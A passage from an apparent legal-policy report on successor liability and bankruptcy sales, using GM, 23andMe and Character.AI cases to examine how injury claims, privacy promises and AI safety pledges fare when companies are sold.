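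New GM was also slow to act. Its staff knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). The law required it to tell the regulator within five business days, but it took about 20 months. For much of that time, its dealers kept selling used cars that had the switch, with certificates stating that the ignition systems met safety standards. The recall eventually covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014).

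The department fined New GM $35 million, then the maximum, for reporting the defect late. In 2015 New GM also forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor in return for prosecutors deferring criminal charges. The sale order did not shield New GM from either penalty, because both were for its own conduct after the sale. The recall duty had passed to New GM as the contract intended, but owners went without a warning while New GM failed to meet that duty.

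New GM also set up a compensation fund run by an outside lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg. According to the fund's final report, reprinted by Autoblog (2015), it received 4,343 claims and accepted 399, 124 for deaths and 275 for injuries. It offered $594.5 million in total. About 90% of the successful claimants, including the families in all 124 death cases, took the money and gave up the right to sue in return. CNNMoney (2015) reported that these families received at least $1 million each.

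The number of deaths is uncertain. GM first acknowledged 13, while AP, in *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*, reported at least 169. The fund's figure is also imprecise because it did not rigorously investigate whether the switch had caused each crash.

Feinberg's staff also ignored the bankruptcy shield. Of the 399 accepted claims, 128, almost a third, concerned accidents before the closing date. The sale order was supposed to protect New GM from those claims, so the company could have argued that it did not owe the money it offered. But New GM was solvent, and Congress was publicly questioning its chief executive. By September 2016 GM had paid roughly $2 billion in penalties and settlements over the switch, according to Fortune (2016). Someone hurt by an obscure start-up's chatbot could hardly count on the buyer to make a similar offer.

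### The 2016 ruling on who was bound

Other owners and crash victims sued, and New GM asked the bankruptcy court to enforce the sale order against them. Their claims for economic losses alone were estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion. The bankruptcy judge mostly agreed with New GM in 2015, but the Second Circuit reversed much of that decision in 2016.

Chin first worked out which claims a sale order can cover. The claim must flow from the seller's ownership of the assets. It must also have arisen before the bankruptcy filing, or result from something the seller did before then. And the seller and the claimant must have had enough contact to make the claimant identifiable.

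| Who was suing New GM | Did the sale order cover the claim? | Could the order stop the suit? |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt by the switch before the closing | Yes | No, because they had no proper notice |
| Owners whose cars lost value because of the switch | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Owners complaining of other defects | Yes | Undecided; it depended on what Old GM knew |
| People who bought an old car secondhand after the sale, unaware of the defect | No | No |
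| Anyone complaining of New GM's own conduct after the sale | No | No |

The owners in the second row did not know in 2009 that they had a claim. Chin held that the order still covered it, because the defect already existed and only Old GM's disclosure of it was missing.

But the Constitution does not allow a court to take away someone's legal claim without due process, which includes fair notice. A bankrupt company can notify unknown claimants through newspaper advertisements, but it has to contact a claimant directly if it knows of the claim or would with reasonable diligence. Old GM had only advertised, even though it knew enough about the switch to have to contact owners directly and federal law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first owners.

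New GM argued that a letter would have made no difference, because the judge had already rejected the same objections from other people. Chin replied that the sale was a negotiated deal in which the attorneys general had won the lemon-law concession without any legal right to it. Owners with billions of dollars in claims could have bargained too, because a day's delay would have cost Old GM more than $125 million. Chin could not be confident that they would have won no concessions.

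GM asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the ruling punished a good-faith buyer for the seller's failure to give notice. The Court declined in 2017. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had warned that such a rule would force bankrupt companies to invite claims regardless of merit, leaving less for other creditors. GM's argument is weak here because New GM took over the business that had produced the trooper's report and the failed tests. It is stronger when the buyer is an outsider and the seller told it nothing.

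The ruling only removed the sale order as an obstacle, and the claimants still had to show that New GM was liable under ordinary law.

### People injured only after the sale

A bankrupt company cannot notify the people its products will injure in the future, because no one can identify them yet. The Second Circuit once illustrated the problem with a company that builds 10,000 bridges, knowing that one will probably collapse and kill ten people, and then goes bankrupt.

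The judge who approved the GM sale freed New GM from such future claims only "to the fullest extent constitutionally permissible", according to Mondaq. How far the Constitution allowed this was less pressing in that case because New GM had promised to cover later accidents. But the question arose directly after the bankruptcy of Grumman Olson, a maker of truck bodies.

In 2003 Grumman Olson sold part of its business under an order that barred successor claims based on any state's law. In October 2008 Denise Frederico, a FedEx driver, was hurt when her truck hit a telephone pole. She and John Frederico sued the buyer in New Jersey, which has the product-line exception. They alleged that Grumman Olson made the truck in 1994 and that it was defective. The buyer was still advertising more than 60 years of experience, though nearly all of that experience was Grumman Olson's.

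Oetken held that the order could not stop the suit. In 2003 nobody could have known that the Fredericos would have a claim, so they had no notice and no chance to object. The buyer argued that it would face decades of uncertainty and that future buyers would pay less. Oetken accepted that these were real drawbacks but found that they did not outweigh due process.

Courts sometimes appoint a representative to bargain for future victims and set aside money for them. This has worked for asbestos and breast implants, where the victims had already been exposed but had not yet fallen ill. It is harder when the victims have had no contact with the product. In the bankruptcy of the aircraft maker Piper, an appeals court refused to let a representative claim money for people who would be hurt in future crashes. Oetken left open whether a representative could ever make an order binding on people like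 the Fredericos.

### When the product is an AI model

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that gave dangerous advice about mixing medicines goes bankrupt and sells the chatbot free and clear in March. A user who was hospitalized in January and complained at the time will probably receive a notice. They can claim a share of what is left of the developer, but the sale order stops them from suing the buyer as the developer's successor. A user who first signs up in April and falls ill in June had no contact with the developer before the sale, so under these rulings the order does not affect them.

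A user who signed up in January but was hurt only in June is a harder case. The order might cover a claim based on the seller's design, because the user, like the owners of Old GM's cars, had dealt with the seller and the flaw already existed. But the buyer was running the hosted chatbot in June and producing every new answer on its own computers, whereas a truck-body company has no control over trucks its predecessor sold years ago. The user can therefore sue over the buyer's own conduct, which a sale order cannot bar.

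Downloadable models are more like the trucks. If the developer had released the weights publicly, copies would keep running on other people's machines, and the buyer might have nothing to do with the harm they cause. The victim may also have no connection to anyone involved, such as a company attacked by a hacker who used the model. A sale order probably couldn't bind that victim, but they would still need a legal theory that makes the buyer responsible for the seller's decision to release the model.

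If the seller knew of the flaw and hid it, the GM ruling helps users considerably. A developer usually has an email address for every account holder, so it would struggle to justify relying on newspaper advertisements. An email that announced the sale without mentioning the flaw would probably not be enough either, because Chin's reasoning assumed that Old GM should have disclosed the defect itself. Internal test results and logged complaints would be the evidence of what the developer knew. The rule also covers what the developer should have known, so avoiding tests may not protect it. It is unclear how much testing this requires of an AI developer. Almost any developer knows that its model sometimes gives bad advice, but that is much less specific than knowing that a particular switch turns too easily.

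A cautious buyer would therefore ask for the seller's safety records before the sale and insist that the notice describe any serious flaws. This would give users a warning they might not otherwise get, but those who receive it may then lose their claims against the buyer.

Even if the sale order does not bar a claim, the claim succeeds only if the buyer is liable under state law. After a bankruptcy, the buyer is more likely to be liable in New Jersey than in California.

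### Two other routes through bankruptcy

A rich company might try to use bankruptcy to deal with injury claims without selling its business or going bankrupt itself. Johnson & Johnson has tried three times. Tens of thousands of people said that its talcum powder had given them cancer, which it denies. In 2021 it used a Texas law that lets a company split in two and divide its debts between the resulting companies. One kept the consumer business, while the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy within days.

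The Third Circuit ordered the case dismissed in January 2023. It held that only a company in financial distress can file in good faith, and that LTL was not in distress because it had the right to draw about $61.5 billion from its corporate family. LTL filed again with less funding within hours of the dismissal taking effect, and a judge dismissed that case as well. Another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Texas in 2024 with a proposed settlement of roughly $9 billion. A judge rejected it in March 2025, finding that the vote was seriously flawed and the releases were too broad.

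LTL's bankruptcy failed because its parent had funded it too well for it to be in financial distress. But if a parent funds the new subsidiary badly, claimants can challenge the split that created it as a fraudulent transfer. A wealthy AI developer that moved its injury claims into a shell company would face the same dilemma, at least in the Third Circuit. Courts in North Carolina have let similar asbestos cases continue for years.

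The other route is for owners to buy protection through their company's bankruptcy. The Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, offered up to $6 billion towards its reorganization plan. In exchange, the plan would have ended opioid lawsuits against the family, including lawsuits by people who had not agreed, although the Sacklers were not bankrupt. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Bankruptcy Code does not authorize this. The ruling did not affect releases that claimants consent to, or a special provision for asbestos cases. The dissenters feared that victims would get less, but the family later offered more, and in November 2025 a judge approved a plan that releases the family only from claims by people who agree.

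After *Purdue*, the founders and investors of a bankrupt AI company cannot use its reorganization plan to extinguish users' claims against them without the users' consent. The buyer of its models is better placed. A free-and-clear order also protects a non-bankrupt company from claims by people who never consented, but courts base such orders on section 363(f), which *Purdue* did not address. Using section 363(f) this way still depends on reading "interest in such property" to include an injured person's claim.

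## 23andMe: promises to customers in a bankruptcy sale

The Bankruptcy Code has a special procedure for one kind of voluntary promise, a company's promise not to pass on its customers' personal data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 and sold the DNA data of about 13 million people. The buyer agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy promises, but the procedure did not require it to.

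### Toysmart and the rule it led to

Toysmart.com, an online toy shop, told customers that their personal information was "never shared with a third party". In May 2000 it announced that it was closing, and it offered its customer list for sale. The FTC heard about this from TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal, and sued the shop on 10 July.

The FTC and Toysmart settled within two weeks. According to CNNMoney's *FTC, Toysmart.com settle* (2000), Toysmart could sell the list only with its whole website, to a retailer in a related market that upheld the original privacy policy. FTC commissioner Thompson wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* that Toysmart's "lack of success does not extinguish this important obligation". Another commissioner, Anthony, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* that finding a similar buyer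 was a poor substitute for asking the customers.

No buyer ever got Toysmart's customer list. In January 2001, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, *FTC vs. Toysmart*, 2001). That was about 20 cents for each of the 250,000 customers.

In 2005 Congress added a rule about personal data to section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, and a new section 332 on ombudsmen. The procedure goes like this:

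1. The rule applies if the bankrupt company had told customers that it would not transfer their personal data to outsiders, and that policy was in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing.
2. If the proposed sale is consistent with the policy, the company does not need an ombudsman.
3. If it isn't, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman. This is an independent person who advises the court.
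4. The ombudsman can report on the policy, on what customers stand to gain or lose, and on less harmful alternatives.
5. The judge can then approve the sale after considering its circumstances, provided that nobody has shown that it would violate some other law.

So a company can break its privacy promise with a judge's permission. The judge only has to find that nobody has shown the sale to be unlawful. A company whose policy already allows it to transfer data when it sells the business can stop at the second step.

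### Which promises counted

Since 2007, every version of 23andMe's Privacy Statement had warned customers that their data might be sold in a merger or a sale of assets, and had said that the statement would still apply to the buyer. In 2022 the company added "bankruptcy" to this list. More reassuringly, older versions included a summary telling customers that 23andMe "does not sell, lease, or rent" their individual data without explicit consent. Until December 2022, a separate notice for Californians also stated in bold that "we do not sell your Personal Information".

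The ombudsman argued that the relevant policy could vary with the date a customer signed up, and that it should include promises the company had made on its website and blogs. Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri disagreed. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 27 June 2025, he held that only the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing counts. Courts mainly use the test to decide whether they need an ombudsman, and they have to decide that quickly.

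On this reading, a company could rewrite its policy the day before it files. Walsh quoted the scholar Christopher Bradley, who had called this "an invitation for mischief". Walsh thought the mischief would be limited, because other laws would still apply to the sale and a judge could appoint an ombudsman anyway.

### From the filing to the winning bid

23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. Perhaps its biggest financial strain was litigation over a 2023 breach in which hackers accessed the data of about 7 million customers. On 31 March the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the US Trustee that any buyer should agree to be bound by 23andMe's privacy policies.

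The company first asked Walsh to rule that it needed no ombudsman, and Walsh declined. It also proposed an independent "customer data representative" in place of an ombudsman but dropped the idea in April, according to Guerrini and McGuire (2025), in *The 23andMe Bankruptcy*. The US Trustee then appointed Neil Richards, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis.

Seven bidders took part in an auction that began on 14 May at $52 million. Regeneron, a drugmaker, won with $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, had set up to buy the business. TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million, and on 13 June Regeneron declined to outbid it.

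By then more than 30 states and the District of Columbia had objected to a sale, mostly on privacy grounds. New York's attorney general and 27 others also sued the company that month (Maundrill, 2026, *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement*).

On 11 June, Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages. On the two main legal questions, Richards could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy policies, or rule out that it would violate state genetic-privacy laws. Richards mainly recommended that 23andMe get separate, express consent from each customer before transferring their data. Failing that, the buyer could hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. The weakest option was to notify customers and remind them that they could delete their data. About 1.9 million people had deleted their accounts by the time of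 the hearing.

### How the deal avoided the consent laws

Many states dropped their opposition before or during the hearing, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Their statutes require genetic-testing companies to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring genetic data to another "person" or, in California, to a "third party".

23andMe argued that a sale that followed its privacy policy did not have to comply with these laws, because section 363(b)(1) mentions other laws only in connection with sales that depart from such a policy. Walsh thought no court had decided this question before. He rejected the argument because it would let a company with a loosely written policy escape state laws that bind a company with no policy at all. Bankrupt companies have to obey the laws on selling firearms and human organs, and he saw no sign that Congress meant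 to treat personal data differently.

The state laws still didn't block the sale, because of how the parties had structured it:

1. 23andMe would move its business and data into a new subsidiary that it wholly owned. Walsh held that this subsidiary was not a "third party" or a separate "person", since otherwise a company would need every customer's consent to reorganize itself.
2. 23andMe would then sell its ownership of the subsidiary to TTAM. None of the statutes regulates who owns a genetic-testing company.

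The states complained that the parties had replaced a structure that needed consent with one that didn't, although the result was the same. Walsh conceded that this argument was not "preposterous", but he expected the parties to choose a third structure if the court insisted on consent. This was a reorganization plan that would make TTAM the owner of 23andMe itself, so no data would move. It might have cost $20 million in delays and fees, and TTAM's extra privacy commitments would not have applied.

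Credit Slips' *The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025) agreed with the result while calling the statute "a textual mess". The ruling may not help every buyer, because Walsh relied heavily on customers dealing with the same staff, the same service and a familiar founder. Walsh wrote that the consent laws could still apply if a company moved data to an affiliate that markets pharmaceuticals, so Regeneron might have had a harder time than TTAM.

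California asked three courts in turn to pause the sale, and all three refused. The sale closed in July 2025. In August, California dropped its appeal over the pause, but in September it was still asking a federal judge to undo the sale, according to *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says* (Geoghegan, 2025).

### What the buyer agreed to

| Term | Where it came from |
|---|---|
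| Keep the privacy policy that was in force at the filing | 23andMe's own statement that the policy would follow the data |
| Let customers delete their data and leave research, in perpetuity | Existing rights, which TTAM agreed to make permanent |
| Obey privacy laws even where they exempt non-profits | TTAM's agreement |
| Share no personal information with insurers | TTAM's agreement |
| Accept limits on later mergers, bankruptcies and asset sales | TTAM's agreement |
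| Form a privacy advisory board and provide two years of identity-theft monitoring | TTAM's agreement |
| Get each customer's consent before the transfer | The ombudsman's recommendation, which Walsh declined to impose |

Some states' laws may already have required parts of this, but most customers gained some protection. The limits on later sales are especially useful because a promise that survives one sale can easily lapse at the next.

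TTAM's concessions were voluntary only in that the court did not order them. Missouri's attorney general credited a coalition of states with securing them. State attorneys general had similarly won the lemon-law concession in the General Motors sale without a clear legal right to it.

TTAM, now called 23andMe Research Institute, had planned to form the advisory board within 90 days of closing, but announced it on 30 October 2025, more than two weeks after that period ended. The New Hampshire Attorney General's *Attorney General John M. Formella Announces $18 Million Multistate Settlement with 23andMe* traces the board and the security requirements to the 2025 sale, although Maundrill described them as results of a settlement that 42 attorneys general reached in July 2026. The Attorney General's announcement adds that the states would probably have obtained similar terms in a settlement if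 23andMe had not gone bankrupt.

It is less clear who could enforce these terms, because they appear in an exhibit to TTAM's contract with a seller that is winding down. However, some states also made their own arrangements with TTAM.

Liability for the breach stayed with the old company, now called Chrome Holding. It has paid customers $46.75 million, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). The 42 governments filed claims for about $100 billion but agreed to accept $18 million. The Plan Administration Trust (2026), which handles the old company's remaining debts, told the court that the agreement expressly does not release TTAM from anything. California sued separately, and Walsh ruled in July 2026 that the company's bankruptcy plan barred the state from seeking money, though not other remedies. California still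 negotiated a $6 million settlement in October, subject to court approval.

Congress has not closed the gap in section 363(b)(1). Three senators introduced the *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) during the 23andMe case. It would bar a bankrupt company from selling genetic data unless each affected person consents in writing after the case begins. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Don't Sell My DNA Act*. Several states passed genetic-privacy laws in early 2025.

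### Safety frameworks have no equivalent procedure

Suppose the developer of the medicine chatbot publicly promised never to share users' chats and never to release a new version until outside doctors had tested its advice, then went bankrupt and auctioned the chatbot's weights and user accounts. The privacy promise would trigger section 363(b)(1), so an ombudsman would review the sale of the chats, but no provision of the Code requires anyone to review the testing promise. The judge could approve the sale for a good business reason even if the highest bidder announced that it would skip the tests.

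The privacy ombudsman might raise the problem anyway, since section 332 mentions "potential costs or benefits to consumers". But section 332 concerns sales of personal data, so there would be no ombudsman if the developer sold only the weights.

Extending the procedure to safety frameworks would probably achieve little by itself. Developers usually reserve the right to revise their frameworks, as the Seoul signatories did, so a buyer that planned to weaken one could argue that the sale was consistent with it. Enforcement would also be difficult. Richards had recommended that TTAM be barred from using data against customers' best interests. Walsh declined to impose this duty because no one was in place to decide what it required or to enforce it. A promise to withhold a model above some level of danger raises the same problem, and judging whether a company has kept it takes more technical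 skill.

Customers of 23andMe could also protect themselves by deleting their data. Closing a chatbot account doesn't offer similar protection against a dangerous model, because the model's weights stay the same and the people it harms may never have had an account.

TTAM probably made its concessions because 23andMe was losing money every day and dozens of states had plausible legal grounds for delaying the sale. A published safety framework doesn't give anyone such grounds, but a statute could. If a state required buyers of model weights to meet certain security standards, Walsh's reasoning suggests that a bankrupt developer would have to comply. The statute would need to cover changes of ownership as well as transfers of the weights, or the developer could avoid it by putting the weights in a subsidiary and selling the subsidiary.

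## Google and Character.AI in 2024: licensing the models and hiring the staff

In August 2024 Google licensed the models of Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities, in a deal that press reports valued at $2.7 billion. Google also hired the start-up's two founders and some of its researchers. It did not buy the company, which kept running the app and stayed liable to families who said its chatbots had harmed their children.

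### Who moved and who was paid

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA before they left in November 2021. When they returned, about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees joined them to work on Google's Gemini models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The start-up's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024).

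Google's licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using its technology and license it to others. The company also kept its app, brand, users and most of its staff. It planned to stop training its own models and build on open ones such as Meta's Llama.

It is less clear where the money went. SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a report that Google was buying out the start-up's investors at $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. Dataconomy (2024), retelling a Wall Street Journal story, said the $2.7 billion covered both this buyout and the licence. Google says it owns no stake in Character.AI, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. These accounts could both be true if Google paid Character.AI, which then bought back its own shares. In its announcement, quoted in CRN's *Google Gets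 Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, Character.AI promised "increased funding" for the business but gave no figure.

A large company may prefer to license a startup's models and hire its staff because this can be quicker than an acquisition and may avoid a merger review. If Google had bought Character.AI's shares, Character.AI would still have kept its liabilities, but Google would have owned a business worth protecting and would have had more reason to pay court judgments against it than to let it go bankrupt.

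### The claims against Google in Garcia

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, about five months before the Google deal. In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the app's designers had made its characters seem like real people, and that her son had become addicted to the app.

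Google replied that its supposed roles as an investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let every claim but one proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At that stage, she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

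Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as Garcia's complaints that it did not check users' ages and that its characters had human mannerisms like stuttering. It was not a product for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The user hospitalized by the medicine chatbot would therefore have a stronger product claim over its missing safeguards than over the advice itself. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment.

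Google stayed in the case on these theories:

| Theory | What Garcia alleged about Google |
|---|---|
| Maker of a component part | The underlying model was invented and first built at Google, which then helped to integrate it into the app |
| Aiding and abetting | Google knew from its own research that the technology was dangerous, and supplied computing that the app could not run without |
| Unjust enrichment | Google received direct access to users' data, including Sewell's |
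| Claims against all the defendants, such as negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices | Google worked with the others to design and market the app |

Under each of these theories, Google would be liable for its own conduct, most of which came before the 2024 deal, rather than as Character.AI's successor. On the component theory, Conway noted that Character.AI's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough, but Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology. On aiding and abetting, Conway distinguished Google's cloud services from an ordinary website open to anyone, because Google had allegedly tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

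The licence itself helped Garcia very little. She argued that Google had profited by gaining access to models trained on users' data. Judge Conway rejected that argument because Florida law requires a direct benefit, and only the allegation that Google had gained access to the data itself survived. A licensee with no earlier dealings with the start-up would probably have escaped every theory of liability that depends on help given before the deal.

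Google might still have won later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that Google could have produced evidence that it or Character.AI had dealt with the early safety concerns, which would have undercut the claim that Google knew the product was defective. Garcia added detail to her aiding-and-abetting claims in July 2025, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

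No court decided whether Google was liable. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with parents in Colorado, Florida, New York and Texas, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026) reports that Garcia's case was settled and dismissed in October 2026.

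### Kentucky's suit against the founders

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google. The complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), has five counts, covering deceptive practices, the collection of children's data, privacy and unjust enrichment, and none relies on successor liability. The state seeks $2,000 for each willful violation of its consumer-protection law, repayment of profits and an injunction.

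Coleman sued the founders for their own conduct, alleging that they personally wrote much of the model's code, directed the company, and released the app although they knew Google had considered similar technology too dangerous to release. People generally remain liable for their own wrongs when they change jobs, so moving to Google doesn't protect the founders. The move doesn't make Google liable either, because an employer is usually liable only for what its employees do while working for it.

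A separate question in Garcia's case was whether a Florida court could hear claims against the founders. She argued that they had used Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules and had then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". Conway let her gather evidence on this and allowed the founders to raise their objection to jurisdiction again. Garcia's theory, piercing the corporate veil, holds owners responsible for a company they have misused, so it does not apply to a licensee that was never an owner.

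The injunction Kentucky requested would bind Character.AI's "successors" and "assigns", as well as any parent company. It might cover a buyer that took over the app, but probably not Google, because Google neither runs the app nor owns Character.AI.

Kentucky's complaint also contains some evidence about whether Character.AI could still carry out safety work after its founders left. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, a major change to its product. Kentucky alleged that children could get around the restriction by entering a false birthdate. The company could evidently still change its policy, but if the allegation is true, it did not enforce the change well.

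### Whether Google was Character.AI's successor

Successor liability normally concerns the buyer of a business, but Google took only a licence. Even if a court overlooked this difference, most elements of the de facto merger and mere-continuation exceptions would be missing.

| What courts look for | Exception | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's owners become owners of the buyer | Both, though New York may not insist on it for mere continuation | The reported buyout was at a fixed price per share, and Google says it took no stake in Character.AI |
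| The seller stops trading and soon dissolves | Both | Character.AI ran the app for more than two years |
| The buyer takes on the debts needed to keep the business running | De facto merger | No reported term of the deal did this |
| Management and staff move to the buyer | Both | The founders and about 30 others moved, but most staff stayed |
| The buyer carries on the same business | Both | The researchers who moved worked on Gemini, while Character.AI kept its app |
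| All or nearly all the assets move | Mere continuation in New York | Google received only a non-exclusive licence |
| The buyer takes the seller's name | Mere continuation in New York | Character.AI kept its name |

The product-line exception from *Ray v. Alad* does not apply either, because Google did not take over the app or trade on the Character.AI brand.

A claimant could argue that this analysis overlooks the value of the staff Google hired. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, contends that Google "gutted" the company by taking Shazeer and several other top people. When Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, Disney agreed to pay only $20 million for some of its assets. If a start-up's value lies mostly in its researchers, a deal that moves them can leave claimants in much the same position as a sale of the whole business.

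That is a reasonable description of the economics, but it doesn't make Google a successor under the existing tests. The people Google hired did not then run the app that had allegedly harmed users. Other factors, such as lawsuits and a costly business, may also have caused the fall in value. Siegler concedes that the safety problems began before the deal. Google seems to have gained little lasting advantage, since Shazeer left for OpenAI after less than two years.

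Garcia's best argument in California would be that much of the price went directly to investors, out of reach of Character.AI's creditors. But the seller in *Ray* received a fair price and then distributed the money to its shareholders, and the sale still did not fall within the traditional exceptions. Garcia would have had to show that the money bypassed Character.AI altogether, and even then the fact that Character.AI did not transfer its business would be a serious obstacle.

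### Whether creditors could recover the money

Fraudulent-transfer law gives creditors a different remedy by letting them ask a court to undo a payment or transfer that a company made intending to cheat them. They can also challenge one made without that intention if the company received too little in return and was either insolvent or left with too little money for its business. Garcia could count as a creditor from the time of her son's death, even though she did not sue until after the deal.

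Each part of the deal needs its own analysis:

- **The licence.** Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive right to its models and seems to have received far more than that right was worth. Creditors lose nothing when a company is overpaid, provided that it keeps the money.
- **The staff.** A company does not own its employees, so their resignation is not ordinarily a transfer of its property. California, where Character.AI was based, also generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. The most valuable thing that left may therefore be something creditors cannot recover.
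- **The investors' shares.** If Character.AI bought back its own shares, it received nothing that its creditors could use. This is the most vulnerable part of the deal, but the defendants would be the investors who were paid, not Google.

A challenge to the share buyout would still be difficult. Character.AI operated for another two years, which suggests it was not insolvent in August 2024. A claimant would have to show that the company should have foreseen large injury claims and kept more money to pay them. One user had already died, but this would help the claimant only if the company knew, or should have known, of a connection with its app.

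The Bankruptcy Code's fraudulent-transfer rule covers transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing. Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), about ten weeks too late for the rule to cover payments made when the deal was announced. The Code also allows claims under state law, which usually reaches back four years. However, section 546(e) protects many payments for shares that pass through a bank, and its exception for deliberate fraud applies only to claims under the two-year rule. If section 546(e) covers the buyout, the bankruptcy estate might be unable to recover payments from August 2024, even with proof that the company meant to cheat its creditors.

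### What became of Inflection's pledges

Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) noted that Google's deal followed similar ones by Microsoft and Amazon, which regulators were already examining. Microsoft's deal, in March 2024, was with Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

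Unlike Character.AI, Inflection had signed the White House pledges in July 2023, and the deal did not release it from them. In May 2024, two months after losing most of its staff, it also signed the Seoul commitments. But the White House promises on testing and security mostly covered new models more powerful than those then available, so a company that stops building such models can keep those promises without doing anything.

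Wang, Huang and colleagues based Inflection's low score on what the company had disclosed by the end of that year, nine months after the deal. There is no comparable score from before the deal, so the score does not show whether the loss of staff made compliance worse.

Some authorities examined the Inflection deal, but on competition grounds. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring the team and licensing the technology together counted as a merger under UK law. It cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. No authority appears to have asked who would carry out Inflection's safety pledges, and no official was responsible for monitoring them.

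The practical loss was probably small in this case, because Microsoft had signed the same White House pledges to test its new models and protect their weights. Google had signed them too but Character.AI had not, so Character.AI's researchers moved to a company that had made more safety promises. If the hiring company had signed nothing, the researchers could have built more powerful models there that none of the pledges covered, while their old employer remained formally committed to testing models it no longer had the staff to build.

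## Character.AI in 2026: selling a chatbot company's models and users' chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, a little over two years after its deal with Google. It plans to sell its app, its models and its adult users' chats to a company formed in November, and to license some of its technology to Disney. The app's buyer wants a court order freeing it from claims over past chats and from any duties it has not accepted. Forty-two attorneys general have objected. Both deals still need the approval of Judge Brendan Shannon, who is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December.

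### How the company found two buyers

Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* records that Disney signed a services agreement with the company in September. On 13 October, Disney agreed to be the stalking horse, or first bidder, for part of the company's assets. It offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain "claims" (rights to sue others).

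Disney did not bid for the app, so the company needed another buyer to keep it running. Shannon approved the auction rules on 4 November, after indicating that he would overrule the states' objections to them. The next day the company filed a template contract for the remaining assets. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the buyer would take everything "as is", and an investigation by an attorney general would not count as a "material adverse effect", the contract's term for a serious problem with what the company was selling.

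On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the stalking horse for these assets, at $10 million in cash plus some assumed debts. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company asked to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. Shannon accepted the bidder on condition that the company name the backer. Harrison Dupré (2026) identified it in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

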